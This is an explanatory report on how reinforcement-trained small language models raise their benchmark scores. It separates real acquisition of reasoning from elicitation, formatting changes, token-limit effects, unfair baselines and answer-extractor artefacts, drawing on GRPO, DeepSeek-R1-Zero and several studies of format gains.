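# Evidence of newly acquired reasoning in small reinforcement-trained language models

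## What is claimed when a small model is said to have learned to reason?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its size is measured by its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the small models discussed here have roughly half a billion to eight billion of them. Since early 2025, many research groups have trained models of this size on mathematics and puzzles by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. Scores usually go up, sometimes several-fold, and the groups often conclude that the model has learned to reason. But several quite different changes in a model can raise its score, so a higher score does not by itself show that the model has learned to reason.

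Most of this work begins with a base model, which its developers have trained only to predict text. Some groups begin with a model that has had further training, so the neutral term for whatever model goes into reinforcement learning is the starting model. Given a mathematics problem, a model can write out working before it commits to an answer, and that working is called its chain of thought. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) recount in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that researchers first got models to show such working by asking them to think step by step, and only later trained them to produce it unasked. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and comparing an early one with a late one shows what changed in between. Marking also requires an answer extractor, a program that searches the model's text for its final answer, often by looking for a box or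 a pair of tags. If the extractor misses a correct answer, the answer counts as wrong.

### One step of training

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the term for training against signals that a machine can check automatically, as opposed to a learned model of what people prefer. For mathematics the signal is usually whether the final answer matches the known one. The commonest algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It samples a group of answers to one question, marks each of them, and gives each an "advantage" that measures how far its reward $r_i$ stands above or below the rest of the group:

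$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group of eight answers of which two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update then shifts the parameters so that the two correct answers become more probable and the six wrong ones less so, in proportion to those numbers. A limit on how far one step can move an answer's probability keeps the change small, as does a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. (Some versions of the formula also carry a bias towards longer wrong answers.)

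The advantage applies to the whole answer, so when a correct answer contains a mistake, training reinforces the mistake too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes the difficulty of assigning credit to individual steps to rewards that arrive only at the end. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will contain a correct answer less than 1% of the time.

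Many research teams add a second reward for formatting. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the required tags earn another, and that a group of eight answers contains two correct ones with tags, three wrong ones with tags and three wrong ones without. Their advantages are about +1.44, +0.16 and −1.12, respectively. The wrong answers with tags score slightly above average, so training on this problem makes them more likely.

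### What DeepSeek reported

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained by RLVR directly from a base model, without first learning from worked human solutions. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is the source of most later claims about small models. The model drew attention for its results on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Its average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the revised report, which matches the version in *Nature*. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the model answered each question repeatedly and its most common answer was scored.

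Training ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote sixteen answers to each of 32 questions. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format, with the format part rewarding reasoning placed inside designated tags. The answers grew steadily longer, although the reward had no term for length. Both accuracy and length jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The number of words that suggest reconsideration, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose to five to seven times its starting level. DeepSeek highlighted an intermediate checkpoint's answer to a problem about an equation with nested square roots. Partway through the algebra, the model stopped, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and began to recheck its steps. DeepSeek took this as a sign that reasoning strategies were developing without instruction, but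 other researchers have since disputed that interpretation.

DeepSeek credited both reinforcement learning and the base model for the ability. In the January abstract of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company wrote that powerful reasoning behaviours had emerged "naturally" through reinforcement learning, and in the revised introduction it referred to novel capabilities. In an appendix to the revised text, it made a more modest claim. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and could already generate plausible candidate solutions, so reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

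R1-Zero was also more than eighty times the size of the largest model that counts as small here. It had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for any one token. DeepSeek had first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME and became repetitive as their answers lengthened. It had more success with another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen family of open models. DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba had released it before the first commercial reasoning model appeared, so its training text could not have included such a model's output. After DeepSeek trained it for about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. The comparison omits the starting model's own score, which would be the most useful baseline.

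### The small replications

Because DeepSeek had published its recipe and weights, others could try the method within days. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known early attempt, applied it to multiplication and to Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 94 from 4, 6 and 25 with 4 × 25 − 6. The game suits RLVR well because a few lines of code can check any solution and generate as many new puzzles as training requires.

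The *TinyZero* team reported that a base model with 3 billion parameters developed "self-verification and search abilities all on its own", and that anyone could reproduce the effect for less than 30 dollars. They found that a 0.5-billion model from the same Qwen2.5 family "fails to learn reasoning", which fits DeepSeek's experience that the starting model has to be good enough. The claim also depends heavily on what "reasoning" means. The Countdown task rewards trying combinations and checking the total, so a model that writes out more combinations before it stops will score higher, and its text will look like search. The score alone cannot distinguish a new ability from an old one that now runs for longer.

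Larger open replications followed. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu et al., 2025) reproduced the joint rise in scores and answer length on a 32-billion-parameter base model, using a different algorithm and no penalty for drift, so the pattern does not depend on the details of GRPO.

### Six ways for the score to go up

Suppose a model is tested on how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but their sum includes the six multiples of 15 twice, so 47 numbers are excluded and 53 remain. Two of the model's eight answers are marked correct before training, and six of eight after training.

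Perhaps the starting model also reached 53 in six of its eight answers, but in four of those it wrote "so there are 53 such numbers", and the extractor read only boxed answers. Training taught it to box its answers, which is a change of format. An extractor that also accepted unboxed answers would have given both models six. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) offers some evidence that this happens in practice. It examined problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model common in this research, rarely solves. Training tended to bring larger gains where more of the model's samples had no final answer, though the correlation was a modest 0.26.

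Training can also raise a model's score by making its answers shorter or longer. If the test cuts answers off at 500 tokens, a starting model that lists the numbers one by one may never reach its total, while a trained model that writes less will. If the limit is generous, the trained model may instead write more, counting all the way to 100 where the starting model stopped early and guessed. In both cases, the trained model still counts the same way the starting model did.

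The starting model's score of two may also be unfairly low, even if the trained model's six is fair. The tester may have put the question to the starting model in a chat format it had never seen, or allowed it one attempt and the trained model several. Tu and colleagues found mismatches of this sort in published comparisons. When they reran widely cited results with the same sampling budgets, prompts and dataset versions for both models, several of the gaps shrank substantially or vanished.

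Contamination is harder to detect from the outside. The problem and its answer may have been on a web page that the base model read during its original training, and reinforcement learning may have made the model better at recalling that page. If the 100 in the problem is changed to 130, the right answer becomes 69, but a model that is reciting will still output 53. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematical training data because they shared word sequences with test questions, but acknowledged that such a filter cannot catch paraphrases. As a check, it tested R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on the 2025 AIME, which was released after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of the problems. This is good evidence against pure recall in one very large model, but a small model from another family needs its own check.

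All four of those explanations leave the model's mathematics where it was. The remaining two concern the mathematics itself. In one, the starting model can correct for double counting, and does so in two answers out of eight. In the other six it subtracts 33 and 20 from 100, leaves out the correction, and arrives at 47. After training it makes the correction six times out of eight. This is elicitation. In the other, the starting model never makes the correction and never finds another sound route to 53, however often anyone asks, and the trained model does. This is acquisition. (For that story the initial two marks would have to be lucky guesses.)

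Real gains can mix all of these. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared twenty released models, eighteen of them with at most 7 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Yang split each change in accuracy into finishing (answering before the token limit), reliability (answering correctly once finished) and reach (solving problems on which the starting model had finished eight attempts and failed every one, minus the reverse cases). At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. When the limit was high enough for the models to finish, most of the gain was reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by sampling again or reading the solutions, and only 3.5% held up.

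Eight failures is a lenient test for calling something new, so the small figure for reach is stronger evidence that little was new. But all twenty starting models had already learned to write long chains of thought, most of them by imitating a stronger model. They may have had little left to acquire, and the result does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning on a plain base model.

### Elicitation and acquisition

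In this report, elicitation means making a model more reliable at what it could already do within a realistic number of tries. Acquisition means gaining a way of solving problems that the starting model did not produce within a stated, large number of tries.

Ability is defined here by counting attempts because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible next token at every step. Any base model could therefore, in theory, write any proof given enough attempts. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, conclude that theoretical possibility is the wrong test and propose using "accessible support" instead: the behaviours a model can practically produce with finite sampling and search. They use "elicitation" for training that changes the odds within that set and "creation" for training that enlarges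 it. Creation corresponds to what this report calls acquisition.

Their argument also explains why elicitation can look so much like something new. If training maximises reward $R$ while paying a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the base model's distribution $p_0$, the best attainable distribution is

$$q^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

so every possible answer $y$ keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Say the base model uses a sound method once in a thousand attempts and an unsound one otherwise, with rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor in favour of the sound method is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and after training the model uses it roughly 96% of the time. Accuracy has gone from 0.1% to 96% and the model does nothing it could not do before. Li and Liu accordingly hold that a higher score shows a change in what a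 model tends to do, and is not enough to show a change in what it can practically reach.

In practice, the formula constrains training less than it appears to. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* dropped the penalty. With a penalty that weak, the formula would let almost any correct answer become dominant, however improbable it was at the start. Sampling limits training instead, because GRPO cannot reinforce an answer that never appears in a group.

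This raises a difficulty for acquisition, because if the starting model never produces a method, it is unclear what training could reward. One reply is that the model may still produce parts of the method. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR first makes a model reliable at small sub-tasks it can already solve some of the time, and that the model can then chain them into long solutions that were absent before. In the divisibility example, training on easier problems might make the model reliable at counting multiples and spotting overlaps, until it starts to produce the full correction and earn reward for it. Li and Liu allow for something similar but expect it to need help from search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. The opposing view, which *Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls prominent, is that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of successful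 behaviour already latent in the base model.

The definitions do not clearly cover a method that the starting model shows once in ten thousand attempts. Such a method is out of reach for any realistic user, but an experimenter who made enough attempts would find it. A claim of acquisition must therefore state the number of attempts, the prompt and the sampling settings, since changing any of these can reveal a hidden method. Absence in 8 attempts is a weaker claim than absence in 1,000, because a method with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each attempt will be missed more than 99% of the time in 8 attempts, but only about 37% of the time in 1,000.

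Learning to reason also means acquiring a method for solving problems, and a correct final answer is imperfect evidence of a method. If the answer to a problem is 53, a model that guesses whole numbers between 1 and 100 at random will almost certainly get it right at least once in a thousand tries. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, can therefore make it look as though a model had a method before reinforcement training when it did not.

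### What hangs on the answer

Whether reinforcement learning teaches a small model new methods or mostly elicits ones it already has affects, among other things, where developers should spend money. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size trained only to imitate R1's written solutions reached 72.6%. If reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing methods, a developer who wants a small model to gain new ones should probably train it on a stronger model's solutions.

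The question also matters for forecasting. To the extent that training only brings out abilities a model already has, sampling the model enough times beforehand should roughly predict the result, and several groups have found that it does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of a base model's original training. Checkpoints that could solve more test problems within several tries generally did better afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) uses the same kind of score, with a large number of tries, to choose among fine-tuned starting models without running reinforcement learning on any of them. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used a different assessment before training, which broadly matched the later ranking of three Qwen models on a health test and correctly put a 4-billion-parameter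 model ahead of an older 7-billion-parameter one. That result is only suggestive for RLVR, because it covers just three models, one of them had 14 billion parameters, and the reward came from a marking rubric.

Successful forecasts do not prove elicitation, because a stronger starting model could be both easier to elicit from and quicker to learn. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also found that reinforcement learning on an early checkpoint raised the share of school-level arithmetic problems the model could solve within 32 tries, and interpreted this as expansion beyond sharpening. The forecasts are also better for whole models than for single problems. On two starting models of 1.5 billion parameters, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* found that the results of other checkpoints that had already been through training were a simpler and better guide to which hard problems would improve than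 signals available before training.

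## How much of the gain is only a change in answer format?

Of the possible reasons for a higher score, a change in answer format is the easiest to check. Anyone with saved outputs from the starting and trained models can mark both sets again with a different answer extractor and see how much of the gain remains. Researchers who have done this with small models have often found that most of the gain disappears, although how much depends on the model, the prompt and the extractor.

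### How an extractor misses a correct answer

An answer extractor is usually a short list of text patterns. Many extractors look for `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command that puts a frame around a result. Others look for a number after four hash signs, or for a line that begins "Answer:". A correct answer in a form that the extractor does not look for counts as wrong. A model can also be marked wrong because it leaves out the backslash in the box command or hits its token limit just before the answer. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, found models copying the placeholder from their instructions where the answer should have gone.

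A correct answer that the extractor finds can still be marked wrong when a program compares it with the key. Chen and colleagues marked answers to one set of competition problems by comparing strings of characters, then again with algebra software that recognises equivalent expressions. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the second method changed 92 of 326 answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. An extractor can also inflate the score if it falls back on the last number in a text, because that number sometimes matches the key even though the model didn't give it as its answer.

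Strict accuracy, $S$, is the share of outputs whose answer is correct and in the required format. Lenient accuracy, $L$, is the share whose answer is correct wherever the model wrote it. The rate of well-formed answers, $q$, is the share of outputs from which the strict extractor can read any answer at all, right or wrong. If a fraction $u$ of the well-formed outputs are correct, and a fraction $v$ of the others, then

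$$S = q\,u, \qquad L = q\,u + (1-q)\,v$$

Dividing a strict score $S$ by $q$ recovers the lenient score $L$ only if $u = v$, which means that format and correctness are independent. Suppose half of a model's outputs are well-formed and 60% of those are correct. Strict accuracy is then 30%, and dividing by one half gives 60%. If 60% of the malformed outputs are also correct, lenient accuracy is 60% and the division gives the right figure. But the malformed outputs may be mostly those in which the reasoning went wrong. If only 20% of them are correct, lenient accuracy is 40%, and the division overestimates it. Training that repaired the format and changed no answers would raise the strict score to 60% in the first case and to 40% in the second.

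### Rewarding a marker

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, measured strict and lenient accuracy on the same outputs before and after training. They took four models that already followed instructions and gave each 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, with a reward that required the answer to follow four hash signs. Their strict extractor took the first number after the hashes. Their lenient one took the same number if it was there, and otherwise the last number in the text. These are the results on 1,319 test problems, in percentages and percentage points:

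| Starting model | Strict accuracy before | Strict accuracy after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | +31.3 | +5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | +19.8 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | +13.9 | −0.2 |

The smallest Qwen model's strict score rose almost sevenfold, but little of that gain seems to come from learning arithmetic. Under lenient scoring, the model solved about 71% of the problems before training and about 75% afterwards. Rewording the prompt, without any training, raised the starting model's strict accuracy from 11% to 54%.

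Two variations on the experiment suggest that the marker is the main cause. When Chang and colleagues still rewarded correct answers but no longer required the hashes, this model's strict gain averaged 7 points over three training runs, compared with 63 with the requirement. When they asked for and rewarded boxes instead, it gained 7 points, compared with 69 with hashes. They attribute the difference to how familiar the model already was with each format. SmolLM2 used neither format reliably at the start and gained about 30 points with either. A large format gain may therefore show only that the experimenter picked a format the starting model did not use.

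The lenient gains are small but, for three of the four models, statistically distinguishable from zero. They still may not be real improvements, because the lenient extractor can also misread answers. To check, the team had two annotators read a sample of responses, without knowing which model had written them, and record the answer each response committed to. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, their judgements put the gain between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how unclear cases are treated, but the sample was small and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30. The annotators' readings therefore show that the strict gain was too large by at least 34 points, but not whether the model's answers improved.

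Strict and lenient scores can also move in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues tested the hash-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen on MATH-500, a harder set of 500 competition problems, and again asked for the answer after hashes. Strict accuracy rose by 8.5 points, averaged over three training runs. But accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points in every run when scored by a program that searches the whole response for a mathematical answer. In one run, 67 of the 500 responses had the correct value in a box and a wrong value after the hashes, including one that derived −50 and then reported 50.

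A format learned in training can persist when the user asks for a different one. Before training, the same Qwen model put its answer after the hashes in 95% of cases when asked to. After training with boxes, that share fell by 35 to 74 points in four of five runs, and almost every response without the hashes had a box instead. In the fifth run, the share rose by 2.5 points. An extractor can therefore understate a trained model's accuracy as easily as a starting model's.

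### Released models and public extractors

Chang and colleagues trained their own models on a marker they chose, so their results don't show how much format matters for models released by other groups. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) generated outputs from released base models and their reinforcement-trained versions, then marked both sets with extractors copied from public code. Lyu included only pairs in which the base model had no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The main tests were multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Developers sometimes take gains on such questions as a sign that training on mathematics has improved general reasoning.

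Lyu then marked the same outputs again with one fixed extractor that applies the same rules to both models. It accepts a letter only where the model has plainly stated it: in a box, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds no such letter, the answer counts as wrong for either model. Let $B_p$ and $T_p$ be the accuracies that a public extractor gives the base model and the trained model, and let $B_f$ and $T_f$ be the accuracies that the fixed extractor gives them. The public extractor then reports a gain of $T_p - B_p$, while the fixed one finds $T_f - B_f$. The format gain $D$ is the part of the reported gain that the fixed extractor does not find, and the format share expresses it as a fraction:

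$$D = (T_p - B_p) - (T_f - B_f), \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{D}{T_p - B_p}$$

(With a strict extractor in the public one's place and a lenient one in the fixed one's, $D$ is the difference between the last two columns of the table above.)

Lyu's worked example compares a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a trained model from the public release SimpleRL-Zoo on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When asked for a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model ended with a boxed B. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct. Over all 500 questions, the gain was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with the fixed extractor. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

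Even a gain of 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, against 7 of the trained model's. In most of those 56, the base model had written out the whole option on its own line, a format the fixed rules do not cover. With an extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math project, which also picks letters out of running text, the gain was 1.0 point. With one from OpenAI's simple-evals, which looks for a line starting "Answer:", there was a loss of 1.8 points. When Lyu had language models read the responses to 80 of the questions, they judged both the base model and the trained model to be 90% accurate. The measured change on the same thousand outputs therefore ranges from a small loss to a gain of 30 points, and it is near zero with the methods that recognize the most forms of answer.

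For the main result, Lyu combined ARC-Challenge with MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Each comparison used one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one public extractor. Forty-six comparisons, from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, showed a clear gain and had outputs that the fixed extractor could read well enough. Their average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. Lyu divided the total format gain by the total gain measured with the public extractors, so that a comparison with almost no gain could not distort the result. The format share was 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

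Among outputs on these benchmarks in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 27% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58% of the trained models'. Nearly all of the base models' other answers were in the text outside a box.

For these models, the switch to boxed answers explains little of the gain in mathematics, the subject they trained on, although it explains most of the apparent transfer to other subjects. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both base and trained models boxed at least 96% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read. Clear gains averaged 9.7 points with a box-only extractor and 9.6 with the fixed one. Chang and colleagues found large format gains on arithmetic, but with hashes as the required marker. The largest were in their two smallest models, which had often left the hashes out before training.

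Since Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, its rules might have produced the result. As a check, two language models labeled 2,720 of the responses with the option chosen in each, and a third settled disagreements. They were not given the correct answers or told which model had written each response. Scoring with these labels gives a format share of 77%. The labels matched the fixed extractor's output 98.6% of the time when it had found a letter. The shares differ mainly because of responses where it had found none, since the answers recovered from those were more often correct for the trained models. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has read the responses.

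Lyu also compared the public extractors with one another. For the same pair of models, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest measured gains differed by a median of 15 points. Some of the widest gaps come from the simple-evals extractor. In 14 of the 25 multiple-choice comparisons where the fixed extractor could read both models' answers well, the simple-evals extractor gave the trained model a score of zero because the model boxed its answers instead of writing the line the extractor needed. Without the two simple-evals extractors, the median falls to about 10 points, which is still larger than many published improvements.

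### How far the 82% carries

The 82% applies to a narrow set of conditions. All four pairs come from one family of releases, and the three pairs built on Qwen models account for almost all of the reported gain. The study also provides little evidence about models much smaller than 7 billion parameters. Lyu tried Qwen2.5-1.5B, but that base model hit the 2,048-token limit on nearly every question, leaving almost nothing to analyze.

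The figure depends partly on Lyu's own choices. Lyu wrote both prompts and applied extractors that look for a box first to multiple-choice benchmarks, where the extractors' developers do not use them. Nearly all of the gain in the calculation comes from those extractors. The format share is about 85% for the two that read only boxes and 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text. Including every comparison with any reported change, up or down, lowers the pooled figure to 75%. Explicitly asking for a box changes the share less than one might expect, from 86% to 79%.

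Lyu did not break down any published score. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper, for instance, reports that one of these models gained 18.6 points on MMLU, but with its own prompt, sampling settings and marking script. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found that 13 of 17 published sets of results of this kind were scored by extracting answers from generated text. Those 13 could therefore include a format gain, but its size is unknown.

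The result also did not hold for a larger model. On a pair with 32 billion parameters, which a different group had trained with a different method, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had stated in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters and below. But size may not be the cause, because the 32-billion base model already boxed its answers 99% of the time when asked to, which left training little to correct. The trained model wrote a box in only 15% of its outputs when not asked for one. A small base model that already boxed its answers might show just as little format gain.

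For one of the four original pairs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor, the share of the MMLU gain that was format gain varied greatly with the prompt. It was 86% to 88% under the main study's prompts, but only 31% in an early trial where Lyu replaced the instructions built into the model's chat format with a new request for a boxed letter. In that trial, the gain was 18.0 points with the box-only extractor and 12.4 with the fixed extractor.

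With this prompt, the trained model scored 12.4 points higher than the base model, mostly because it gave a readable answer more often. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, against 24% for the trained model. Among the outputs with a readable answer, 55.8% of the base model's and 56.7% of the trained model's were correct. Answering more often raises the score under the fixed extractor and is a real improvement for someone using the model, but it is weak evidence of better reasoning.

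### When there is no answer to read

When an output contains no answer, the model may have worked out the solution and failed to write it down, or it may never have had one. Grading the text again cannot show which happened. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when studying self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and may revise it. Their study involves no reinforcement learning, but it compares first and revised answers much as a reinforcement learning study compares outputs from the starting and trained models.

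They sorted each pair of answers by whether the extractor could read them. The change in accuracy is then exactly the sum of three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The content part is the change from questions where the extractor could read both answers. The recovered part is the gain from unreadable first answers with correct, readable revisions, and the lost part is the negative effect of correct first answers with unreadable revisions. On MMLU, revision appeared to raise the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by 14.5 points, but the content part was only 0.8 points. Nearly all of the apparent self-correction came from giving the model a second chance to write a readable answer.

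Changing the wording of the prompt could even turn a measured loss from self-review into a gain. A 4-billion-parameter model lost 6.8 points on school arithmetic when it reviewed its work under prompts that often led it to run out of tokens before it finished revising. With repaired prompts, it gained 1.0 point. In both cases, changes in the content of its answers, rather than their format, accounted for only −0.3 points. Revision did change the answers of some smaller models, usually for the worse. A 2-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points on ARC-Challenge from changes in content, but more than half of that loss was missing from its score because the extractor recovered other answers.

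A recovered answer could still be a real correction that came with better formatting. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping each response as it was, adding a short request for the final answer, and blocking every token that could not be part of one. For a multiple-choice question, the model could produce only an option letter. This made every answer readable, and the 9-billion-parameter model's apparent gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. In six of the fourteen combinations of model and task they tested, the extractor had failed on more than 8% of first answers. In those six, forcing the answers removed between 55% and 85% of the difference between the apparent gain and the content part, with a median of 71%.

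What remains could be real correction or a side effect of the test. Forcing an answer gives the model one more small attempt at the question, and on multiple-choice questions a model with no answer in its working will still produce a letter, which may be a lucky guess. Luck is less of a worry with free numerical answers. Prompting the 4-billion-parameter model to finish the sentence "Therefore, my final answer is" produced the right number for 63.5% of its unreadable arithmetic responses, compared with 19.2% for the full process of review and revision, so many of those responses evidently needed only a last line. The same test would work on the stored outputs of a starting model and a trained one, if the experimenter could still run both models.

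### A lower bound on the real gain

In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen3 models by GRPO on practice problems chosen to resemble the test. They wanted to know how much of the gain was more than formatting, a quantity they call "latent improvement". They asked how much the model must have improved even on a generous view of the unreadable outputs, without trying to interpret those outputs.

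Let $C$ mean that the model has reached the correct answer, whether or not a program can read it, and let $W$ mean that the output is well-formed. The marking program counts an output as accurate, $A$, when both hold. Subscripts 0 and $T$ stand for before and after training. Every accurate output is correct, so after training

$$P(C_T) \ge P(A_T)$$

For the starting model, the derivation needs an upper limit on the share of correct outputs. Its measured accuracy is $P(A_0) = P(W_0)\,P(C_0 \mid W_0)$. The bound's one assumption is that well-formed outputs are at least as likely to be correct as outputs in general, or $P(C_0 \mid W_0) \ge P(C_0)$. It follows that

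$$P(C_0) \le \frac{P(A_0)}{P(W_0)}$$

and subtracting gives

$$P(C_T) - P(C_0) \;\ge\; P(A_T) - \frac{P(A_0)}{P(W_0)}$$

The fraction on the right is the division from earlier, a strict score divided by the rate of well-formed answers. It overestimates the starting model's accuracy whenever malformed outputs are worse than well-formed ones. This is harmless here because it can only lower the estimate of the model's improvement.

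Lyu's sample gives some support for the assumption. The base models' answers were correct about 64% of the time when the fixed extractor could read them, while the language-model readers found a correct answer in 39% of the outputs it could not read. Much of the difference arises because about a third of the unreadable outputs contained no answer. The bound holds only if the extractor is strict. If it counts stray numbers as answers, it inflates the rate of well-formed outputs, and the calculated improvement is too large.

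The bound is informative for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, where measured accuracy rose from 21.67% to 50.83%. Hübotter and colleagues report a latent improvement of at least 20.95 points, which implies that about 72.5% of the starting model's outputs were well-formed. Dividing 21.67 by 0.725 gives 29.9%, the largest share of problems the starting model could have been getting right under the assumption. Format can therefore explain at most about 8 of the 29 points gained, and the other 21 need another explanation. This is good evidence against a pure format effect, but the test has only 30 problems, and the reported score is the highest smoothed value during training, which favours the trained model.

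On the same test, the bound is useless for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.0%, yet the bound is −26.3 points. The implied rate of well-formed outputs is about 61%, and dividing 52.5% by 0.61 gives roughly 86%. The calculation therefore allows for the starting model having really solved 86% of the problems, which is hard to believe. Hübotter and colleagues count a response as malformed if it reaches the limit of 8,192 tokens, and long, unfinished responses are probably most common on the hardest problems. In that case the assumption still holds, but the calculation counts far too many of the unfinished responses as correct. A negative bound doesn't show whether the model improved or got worse.

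The two cases differ because their allowances for format differ in size. The allowance equals $P(A_0)\,(1/P(W_0) - 1)$, so it grows with the starting model's accuracy and with its share of malformed outputs. It is about 8 points for the 8-billion model and about 34 for the 4-billion model, where it is more than four times the improvement being tested. The bound therefore works best when the starting model has low accuracy and few malformed outputs, or after the experimenter has made malformed outputs rare by raising the token limit and fixing the prompt.

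Lyu's ARC-Challenge example has enough figures to calculate the bound and an independent check to compare it with. The fixed extractor could read 444 of the base model's 500 outputs (88.8%) and marked 78.4% of the 500 correct. Dividing 78.4 by 88.8 gives an upper limit of 88.3% for the base model's accuracy. The trained model scored 88.2%, so the guaranteed improvement is −0.1 points. The 9.8-point gain that remained after the change of extractor could therefore be entirely a change in format. This agrees with the independent check, in which readers found the two models equally accurate.

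## Was the starting model measured fairly?

A better extractor can recover a correct answer that the starting model wrote in an unexpected form, but it can't help if the prompt, token limit or sampling settings kept the model from writing a correct answer. Because a gain is the difference between two scores, every point missing from the starting model's score adds a point to the apparent gain from training. Base models are particularly easy to underestimate because they haven't been trained to respond to questions with answers.

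### A continuation is not always an attempt

A base model given a mathematics problem produces a probable continuation of the text, which may be a solution or the next problem on the worksheet. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) gives the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model could similarly continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong, and an extractor that reads only the letter would record a failure.

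Chan and colleagues argue that the way base models are originally trained undermines any test of their reasoning. This training favours statistically likely text, and correct answers are a by-product. When a base model gets a problem wrong, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the ability or was not attempting the problem. They call this the instruction-following confound. Later training reduces it, because the training examples or rewards consistently favour successful answers. A higher score after such training therefore mixes better reasoning with a greater tendency to answer the question.

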